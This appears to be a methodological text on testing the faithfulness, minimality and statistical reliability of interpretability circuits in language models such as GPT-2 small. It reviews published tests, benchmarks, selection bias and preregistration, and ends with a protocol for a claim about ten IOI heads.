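None of these scores comes with a threshold for deciding whether a circuit is close enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three significance tests on a circuit's connections. Each test's null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis.

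| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | Number of prompts on which the circuit scores higher |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model are unrelated to the full model's scores | A general measure of dependence (HSIC), compared with its values after shuffling the pairs of scores |
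| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant one does, over 90% of the time | How often it does so |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant connections. Shi and colleagues obtained them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times and corrected for the number of connections tested.

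They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled Tracr models, two from small trained transformers (one for induction and one for completing Python documentation), and two from GPT-2 small (the IOI and later-year circuits).

| Test | Both Tracr circuits | Induction | Python documentation | IOI | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
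| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test doesn't necessarily mean a circuit is poor, because the test counts only which of the two scores is higher, not by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly too low fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. An IOI circuit that usually keeps somewhat less than the full logit difference will fail even if it is useful.

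Passing a test is also weak evidence when the test uses few prompts, because such a test rarely rejects anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

The failure on minimality is more informative. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, because they tested heads rather than connections and measured each head's effect after removing others. In the example with two identical chains, the combined circuit passes their criterion but fails a test that removes one part from an otherwise intact circuit. A circuit with backups is likely to do the same.

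Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, the whole-circuit counterpart of testing for causal enrichment. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the model. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits of equal size from the rest of the model. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, although the two from GPT-2 failed every idealised test. When the replacement signals came from a corrupted prompt, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the IOI or later-year circuit alone, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it, because the result can depend on quirks of the test prompts.

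### Scoring a method over many circuit sizes

A method that ranks components can produce a circuit of any size, and a score at one size may flatter it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, therefore scores each method on nine circuits that contain from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. For each one it resamples everything outside the circuit and computes the fraction restored, *f*. Plotting *f* against circuit size gives a curve, with the full model as its last point. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the two summaries that MIB takes from it:

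- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and overshooting the model counts in the method's favour.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Lower is better, and overshooting counts against the method.

CPR is suited to finding components that help the model perform the task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what makes the right answer less likely.

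*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes both areas as sums of trapezoids. Between neighbouring sizes *s₁* and *s₂*, CPR gains (*s₂* − *s₁*) · (*f₁* + *f₂*)/2, and CMD gains the same with |1 − *f*| in place of *f*. The step from 50% to 100% therefore has half of the total weight, and small circuits have little effect on either score. A method whose circuits do nothing up to 5% of the connections and match the model perfectly from 10% would still get a CMD of about 0.07, compared with about 0.75 for random selection.

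Three teams entered eight methods in the shared task's circuit track, which used MIB's private test set. These are some of the results for the IOI task:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5-0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (existing baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Selection of stable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
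| Scoring of whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The third method drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign when it resamples the training prompts. It had some of the best CMD scores overall, but it did worse than the simplest version of EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.09). The path method was among the best in GPT-2 but poor in Qwen, so a single leaderboard position is weak evidence of how a method will do on a new model.

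The CMD and CPR columns cannot describe the same circuits. The averaging method has a CPR of 2.43, which is the area under its curve, so the area between that curve and 1 must be at least 1.43. Yet its CMD, which measures that second area, is 0.03. The method must have selected one series of circuits to exceed the model's performance and another to match it.

The leaderboard is still open, and the ranking of newer methods keeps changing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which replaces the gradient step in attribution methods, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with another new method, Matryoshka Attribution, on MIB's public test data. JuntaLearner had the better CMD, and Matryoshka Attribution had the better CPR. Most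 of the CPR lead came from the part of the curve above 1, where circuits exaggerate the model's preference, so CMD is the better measure for explaining the model.

### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

Benchmarks and search methods both rely on the assumption that a circuit with a higher faithfulness score is a better account of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing circuits of equal size. They used 14 tasks, four with published circuits in trained language models (including IOI) and ten from InterpBench.

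They measured each circuit in two ways, using a separate set of 100 prompts for each. Faithfulness was how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, measured by KL divergence. Held-out behaviour was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when that answer was wrong. On the later-year task, they counted acceptable years instead. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the more faithful circuit had the worse held-out behaviour.

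The controlled experiment used no search method. Instead, the researchers edited each known circuit by replacing between one part and 75% of its parts with an equal number from outside. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. The type of ablation mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On the later-year task, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, which is about chance. In those misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

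The researchers then ran four search methods 30 times on each task. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by gradient-based optimisation. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in held-out behaviour among those pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
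| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The loss of 11.75 points is by far the largest in the table, and it applies only to misranked Edge-SP pairs under zero ablation. With resampling, the average losses were below 2 points. Some of the misrankings under resampling may be noise, because Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference, and on most of these tasks one prompt with one of its three replacement prompts can create a difference of a third of a point. In the controlled experiment, only 12% of the misrankings on language-model tasks led to a loss of 5 points or more with resampling, compared with 65% under zero ablation.

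Replacing KL divergence with logit difference or probability difference in the faithfulness formula did not help much. Under resampling, the share of pairs from the search methods that faithfulness misranked fell from 18.0% to 16.4% with logit difference and to 17.6% with probability difference.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The circuit's parts normally work with signals from the rest of the model, and ablation changes those signals, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

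This is good evidence that rankings depend on the surrounding signals, but weaker evidence that restoring signals reveals the better circuit. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it might overturn some correct rankings too. The researchers also note that restored signals can carry information that the circuit would not compute on its own.

Their standard of good behaviour has a similar limit. They measured the held-out answers with everything outside the circuit resampled, so the standard is itself a form of faithfulness and naturally agrees best with scores based on resampling. The high misranking rates under zero ablation partly repeat Miller and colleagues' finding that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. This supports the fairly modest practical advice to compare candidate circuits by their answers on fresh prompts as well as by their scores, and to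 distrust a preference that appears under only one ablation.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

All the tests so far sample prompts and replacement values, so a circuit may fail on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use software that proves statements about every input in a continuous region. They offer two guarantees, each up to a set tolerance in the output:

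- *Input robustness*: the circuit agrees with the full network on every input within a small distance of the given examples, with fixed values replacing the parts outside the circuit.
- *Patching robustness*: on the given examples, the circuit agrees with the full network whichever values replace the outside parts, as long as some input in a chosen region would produce them.

To check input robustness, the software joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeds both the same input, and proves that their outputs never differ by more than the tolerance.

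The researchers tested this on small image classifiers, including networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling kept their agreement throughout the neighbourhood in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits did so in every case, as the method guarantees, and were only slightly larger. Finding each certified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. Certifying patching robustness took up to 90 minutes.

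These circuits had on average between 5 and 66 parts, which were single neurons for the digits and image filters for the other networks. The researchers did not obtain such a guarantee for a model like GPT-2, and they say that current verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models. The guarantee would also need a different meaning for text, because a slightly altered word embedding usually corresponds to no word, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image.

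Hadad and colleagues' work on minimality applies more widely. They distinguish between circuits that break when any *single* part is removed and circuits that break when any *set* of parts is removed. For example, a circuit might combine three signals, *y*, *x* and *x*, by exclusive or, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of *x* cancel, so the output is *y*. Removing any one signal breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of *x* leaves it working. A search that tests one part at a time would therefore stop with all three signals still in the circuit.

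They prove that one pass of such a search does reach a circuit with no removable set if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Their combined guarantee is monotonic under certain conditions. Ordinary faithfulness isn't, because adding a head that opposes the right answer can make a good circuit match the model less closely. Shi and colleagues saw this in the IOI circuit, whose faithfulness went up and down as they removed connections.

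### What a pass supports

A pass supports different claims about the circuit and about its members, and always for the prompts and the ablation used in the test:

| Test passed | The circuit | A single member |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Can produce about the same output without the rest of the model | Nothing, since it may be idle or even harmful |
| Completeness | Omits nothing that matters, for the sets of heads tried | Nothing about whether it is needed |
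| Minimality (Wang and colleagues) | Contains no part without a detectable effect | Affects the output in at least one condition, perhaps only after other heads fail |
| Equivalence | Shows no clear tendency to score above or below the model | Nothing |
| Independence | Leaves no detectable trace of the task in the rest of the model | Nothing |
| Minimality (Shi and colleagues) | Has no connection that is clearly dispensable by itself | Matters more than most random additions while the rest of the circuit is intact |
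| Low CMD | Belongs to a series that mostly tracks the model across sizes | Nothing, as the score belongs to the ranking method |
| Provable robustness | Agrees with the network throughout a stated region | Nothing, unless the circuit is also provably minimal |

Only the minimality tests support a claim about a named head or connection, and they don't show what it does. For the IOI circuit, the 87% is evidence that the 26 heads together can produce most of the model's logit difference. It isn't evidence that a particular head, such as 11.2, contributes to the right answer in a normal run, and the noising result for that head suggests that it makes the right answer less likely.

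## Choosing components without tuning them to the test

Chouman and colleagues suggest adding patching scores to their descriptions of heads. The retrieved heads would then very probably beat randomly chosen heads in a patching test, but partly because they were selected using the same score that the test measures.

Choosing the heads with the highest scores can go wrong in two ways, which need different remedies. The scores may be high by chance on the particular prompts used, in which case the effect disappears on new ones. Or the scores may hold up on new prompts, but the heads still don't explain how the model does the task.

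### The best seven of 144 useless heads

Even if none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect on the logit difference, their measured scores would differ, because each score comes from a limited sample of prompts and a head may help on some prompts and hurt on others. If the scores followed a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the best head would score about 2.6σ and the best seven would average about 2.0σ. The same seven heads would average about zero on fresh prompts, because their high scores came from selection bias.

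Repeating the experiment on the original prompts won't reveal the problem, because the model is deterministic and the same patches on the same prompts give the same scores.

The bias can be large enough to matter. Suppose each head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10% of the clean-to-corrupted gap. Over 80 prompt pairs, σ is then 1.1%, and the best seven heads average 2.3% each. If the effects add up, patching all seven on those prompts seems to restore 16% of the gap, more than the 11.7% restored by the seven reference heads in Chouman and colleagues' experiment.

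Comparing the chosen heads with random heads doesn't help if the comparison uses the same prompts that were used to choose them. If the heads' effects are additive, no other set of seven can have a larger total effect on those prompts than the seven highest-scoring heads, so a test against 999 random sets will give the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. Using more prompts reduces σ but doesn't change this p-value.

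Selection bias also exaggerates real effects. If the true effects vary between heads as much as the noise does, the top seven heads will average 2.9σ on the selection prompts and half that on fresh ones. The exaggeration is probably small for the strongest IOI heads. Head 10.6's denoising effect of 0.31, which varies widely between prompts, would have a standard error of about 0.07 with 80 pairs. Noise of that size can't explain head 9.9's effect of 2.575, but it can easily change which weak heads are selected.

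Chouman and colleagues' retrieval result may contain some selection bias, because they compared their best combination of fields with the average of the random divisions of the same text. It would be fairer to compare it with the best of as many random divisions as there were combinations of fields.

### When a high score misses the mechanism

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, the seven IOI heads with the largest denoising effects will restore the answer on thousands of fresh prompts. But they include almost none of the heads that detect the repeated name, so they don't explain how the model chooses between the names.

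*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines two scores for explanations that mark the most important words in a text. Sufficiency measures how well the model preserves its answer when given only those words, and comprehensiveness measures how much the answer changes without them. According to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Hsia and colleagues found that one can inflate both scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. Both scores depend on what the model does with incomplete texts, which can change while its behaviour on complete texts stays the same. Circuit faithfulness has the same weakness because it depends on what the model does with ablated signals.

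### Adding heads until the circuit passes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects in boxes. A text might start with a peach in Box 1, add the instruction "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". They used path patching to find one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects added later.

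In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ranked heads by patching effect and cut each list at its elbow, where the scores level off. This gave 33 heads for the later objects, but the circuit was not faithful enough, so they added heads one at a time until it reached 90% of the full model's accuracy, which took 41 heads.

Tang and colleagues describe this step openly and had a reasonable purpose for it, since comparing what the heads do in the two circuits requires circuits that work. Their main results are also for a different model, CodeLlama-13B, for which they report the head counts from the elbow rule. But they stopped adding heads to the Gemma circuit when it reached 90%, so that figure can't also be evidence that the method finds faithful circuits. The experiment did show that the circuit needed 41 of the model's 208 heads to reach 90%. Adding random heads to the original 33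 would show whether the choice of the last eight mattered.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to maximise a circuit score by removing connections from GPT-2 small. The program earns a reward for each connection removed and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka recognises that the program might find circuits that score well without reflecting how the model works, and treats this as reward hacking (earning a reward without doing what the designer intended).

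Khadka therefore checked the circuits for seven tasks that were not in the training set. As expected, removing the circuit from the full model destroyed the behaviour, leaving a faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits of the same size scored 0.00. Khadka also checked whether the circuits contained the components that earlier researchers had named for six of the tasks. The circuits contained every named component for four of these tasks and all but one for the other two.

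Checking for reward hacking is good practice, but circuits with hundreds of connections can pass these checks too easily. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, and each head takes part in roughly 420. The circuit for subject-verb agreement had 480 connections and contained 11 of the 12 named components. A random draw of 480 connections would include at least one of any given head's connections 99.8% of the time. If one connection is enough for a head to count as found, random circuits of the same size would do at least as well.

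The removal check also can't detect unnecessary connections. On the IOI task, Khadka's program kept 1,123 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.96, while the ACDC search reached 0.90 with 211. A comparison with the attribution method EAP-IG at equal circuit size is more convincing. On nine of ten tasks, the program's circuits were at least as faithful as the connections that EAP-IG ranked highest.

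None of these checks deals with selection bias. Khadka generated twenty prompt pairs per task and kept the most faithful of sixteen attempts. If all sixteen were equally good, the best would still score about 1.8 standard deviations above their average on the pairs used to choose it.

### Fresh prompts and private test sets

The simplest protection against selection bias is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. How different the sets should be depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues built their IOI prompts from 15 templates, so if the two sets differed only in names, they would share any quirks of those templates. Using some templates for selection and the rest for testing shows whether the heads also matter for new sentence forms.

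Researchers must not use the test prompts to make any decision, including how many heads and which token positions to patch. If a researcher tries twenty equally good versions of a method on the test prompts and reports the best score, luck alone raises that score by about 1.9 standard deviations.

A benchmark can prevent tuning to the test by keeping the test prompts private. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning the method and a public test set for quick checks. Users then submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For the IOI task, the private prompts contain names and objects that do not occur in the public training and test sets. *MIB* also includes two multiple-choice tasks that circuit researchers had hardly studied, because repeated work on familiar tasks can produce methods that suit only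 those tasks.

Users can tune a method to MIB's corruptions, or to its scoring formula, without seeing a private prompt. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and users know which kinds of corruption the benchmark uses. Mueller and colleagues have good reason to fix the partners, because the corruption largely defines the task and scores from different corruptions would not be comparable. But a high rank shows only that a method succeeds with the interventions MIB uses.

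### A different intervention at the test

Researchers can check whether a result depends on one kind of intervention by selecting components with one kind and testing them with another. For example, they might choose IOI heads by replacing all the names, then test them by reversing who gives the drink.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how interventions can distinguish circuits that fresh prompts cannot. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to A and B, the two parts of an OR gate. A circuit containing only A, only B or both matches the network on every ordinary input. But when the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, while the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Likewise, the circuit with only A wrongly predicts 0 when B is forced to 1. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the result of every intervention.

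Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) built similar tests into a software library, which they describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One test changes the prompts and scores the circuit again. Paraphrasing the prompts or adding an irrelevant sentence should not change the answer, but swapping names or roles should. Another test scores the circuit on a related task, which for IOI uses prompts with a two-sentence context.

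The library divides the circuit's score on the altered prompts by its score on the originals. This ratio can mislead. If a paraphrase halves the full model's logit difference, a perfect circuit's will halve too, and the ratio of 0.5 will look like a failure. It is better to compare the circuit with the full model on each set of prompts.

A real failure is also hard to interpret, because a new intervention can measure something different. For example, the IOI induction heads lose most of their effect under symmetric token replacement, but this doesn't show that they are irrelevant. Researchers should therefore write down which heads they expect to keep their effect, and why, before they run the second test. If both interventions put the model into similarly unnatural states, their results may agree only because of those states.

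### Deciding the details in advance

The number of heads chosen can change the conclusion. Chouman and colleagues found that their retrieved heads did worse than random ones at set sizes of 7 and 15 but better at 30. They reported all the sizes, whereas reporting only one would have hidden this reversal.

Preregistration removes this freedom. Before the test, the researchers publish a dated plan that fixes the set size, the threshold, the metric and small rules such as how to break ties. If Tang and colleagues had registered a size of 33 heads, their 90% threshold would have been a real test, and the circuit would have failed it.

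A registered plan can still be poor. Mahale, who ran thousands of versions of one circuit analysis, had registered a rule for choosing the size of each circuit, but it returned no circuit in 52% of cases. A registered comparison with random circuits was also misleading. The circuits from the search looked less consistent than random ones, because large random circuits touch every component and all received the same description. Comparing circuits of equal size reversed the result. Mahale reported both the registered comparison and the correction, so readers can see which came first. When nobody knows the right size in advance, researchers can register a series of sizes and report the results for every size.

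### Running the method on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for interpretability methods. Researchers run the whole method on copies of the network with random weights and count how often it does at least as well as on the trained network. The formula for the p-value is the same as in the test against random sets of heads, with random networks in place of random sets.

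The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers used to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. Individual words reveal a lot about sentiment, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers.

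Circuits need a modified version of this check. An untrained GPT-2 has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so its clean and corrupted runs differ little, which makes the fraction restored unstable. Resetting only some of the layers, or using a partly trained copy, may preserve enough of the behaviour to measure.

The paper calls removing such artefacts "a low bar". The check rejects methods that find explanations where there is nothing to explain, but not methods that always select heads active in every task, because training produced those heads too.

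### Looking at the results early

Researchers often check an experiment's results as they come in and stop when the answer looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra check is another chance to stop on a result that is due to luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every prompt pair. The probability that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%, so the guarantee holds whenever researchers stop.

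The simplest version works for any score between 0 and 1, but its intervals are wide. After 2,000 prompt pairs the margin is ±0.07, compared with ±0.03 for a similar interval with a fixed sample size. Asiaee also uses a narrower version based on betting. To test whether the true average could be *m*, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and whose money is multiplied after each prompt pair by

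*1 + stake × (score − m)*

The gambler sets the stake before seeing the score. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The method rules out any value of *m* for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. It rules out wrong values quickly when scores vary little. In Asiaee's IOI experiment, the margin after 2,000 pairs was about ±0.005.

That experiment restored the clean outputs of circuits with 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, and the average fraction restored was between 0.959 and 0.972. Establishing that a circuit restores at least 0.90 took 102 prompt pairs for the largest circuit and 110 for a circuit of three name movers. The intervals are precise, but they are little help in deciding which circuit better explains the task, because the experiment used denoising. Asiaee also clipped each score to the range from 0 to 1, so a patch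 that overshoots the clean run gets a perfect score. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate of a chosen quantity and cannot show that the quantity captures the mechanism.

The intervals also do not account for choosing among many candidates, unless one corrects them. Asiaee's simplest suggestion is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 144 heads, this makes the simplest fixed-sample interval 1.5 times as wide. For all 220 billion sets of seven heads, the interval becomes only 2.8 times as wide, but restoring its original width takes about eight times as many prompts, and testing on fresh prompts usually takes fewer.

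### Reporting every defensible analysis

A researcher who takes all these precautions has still chosen one of many reasonable analyses. Mahale measured how much that choice matters, and did so for a legal reason. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit would be poor evidence of that logic if two competent analysts could use the same software and reach contradictory conclusions.

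Mahale studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. A fixed program then wrote a short statement of each circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

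The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", described 41.1% of the circuits. The next, "late layers, sparse", described 28.5%. The table shows how often two analyses led to different statements:

| Content of the statement | Held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size | Nothing | 73.2% |
| Location and size | Metric | 59.4% |
| Location only | Nothing | 57.3% |
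| Location and size | Number of connections | 27.5% |
| Location only | Number of connections | 27.1% |
| Location and size, random circuits | Number of connections | 42.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. At equal size, the circuits agree more often than random ones, but more than a quarter of pairs still place the behaviour in different parts of the model. The connections overlap very little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04.

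These figures probably overstate how much *good* analyses disagree. Mahale included every analysis that returned a circuit, whether or not the circuit could do the task. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Few researchers would publish one as an explanation. All the circuits with at least 5,000 connections received the same statement, so their agreement isn't informative either. A more useful figure would be how often analyses disagree when their circuits reach a preset level of faithfulness. The results also cover only one task in one small model.

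Despite these reservations, the study makes it hard to trust a location found by a single analysis. Reporting every defensible analysis prevents researchers from picking the one they like. But it does not reveal an error that all the analyses share, and someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible.

### Stating the assumptions

A patching result supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that authors should list these assumptions, and sum up their case as "Validation is not identification." A high score shows that an intervention changed the output, but does not by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the reason.

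They say activation patching assumes that the selected components cover all the causal routes, that patching doesn't activate parallel routes that are normally dormant, and that the metric captures the behaviour. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, and list the assumptions in the main text. Authors should test each core assumption, estimate how much a violation would matter, or say what finding would count against it. They also want authors to explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption were false.

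Lin and Liu's evidence that the field neglects this is less convincing. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a larger sample of thirty, but the coders for that sample read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have seen such a section. Lin and Liu also criticise Wang and colleagues for never engaging with the possibility of parallel routes, although that study discovered the backup name movers and reported large failures of completeness.

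Listing assumptions doesn't make them true, and Lin and Liu accept that the list could become a formality. It is still useful because writing it makes authors state exactly what they claim, and a modest claim needs fewer assumptions.

### A protocol for a claim about ten heads

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that corrupting ten chosen heads in GPT-2 small removes at least 20 percentage points more of the IOI logit difference than corrupting ten random heads from the same layers. The 20 points are an example, and the researcher should use the smallest difference they would consider important. To make this claim, the researcher has to assume that the logit difference fairly measures the choice between the names, and that the effect is not peculiar to one kind of corruption. They don't have to assume that the ten heads cover every causal route, because they aren't claiming that the heads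 form a complete circuit.

1. Divide the prompts. Use eight of the 15 templates and half the names for selection, and keep the rest for the test. Generate 400 prompt pairs for each.
2. Register the plan. It states that there will be ten heads, that the selection will use noising with all the names replaced, and that the researcher will break ties at random. It also names the metric, the 20-point margin and both test corruptions. Denoising with all the names replaced is not one of the tests, because the heads that detect the repeated name should have almost no effect there.
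3. Select the heads. Corrupt each of the 144 heads separately on the selection prompts and take the ten with the largest effects. To see how high luck alone could lift the top ten, give each prompt pair a random plus or minus sign, multiply all its scores by that sign, and select again. Repeating this many times requires no further runs of the model.
4. Draw 999 random sets, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.
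5. Corrupt the selected set and every random set on the test prompts. Do this once with all the names replaced and once with Mary giving the drink. This takes 800,000 runs of a small model on single sentences.
6. For each corruption, subtract the average loss for the random sets from the loss for the selected heads, and calculate a 95% interval for the difference. Use a confidence sequence if anyone will look at the results before the end.
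7. Repeat the analysis with other defensible choices, such as mean ablation or a difference in probability, and report every result. These repetitions show how far the finding extends, but they do not replace the registered test.

The claim is refuted if the whole interval lies below 20 points under either corruption. For example, a difference of 8 points with an interval from 5 to 11 would refute it, even though the selected heads did more damage than random ones. The claim passes only if both intervals lie entirely above 20. Otherwise, the question stays open until the researcher tests more prompts.

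The random sets also show whether the ten heads are unusual within their layers. If 50 or more of the 999 sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads, the p-value is above 0.05. The researcher then has no good evidence that the ten heads are unusual, even if their average advantage is more than 20 points.
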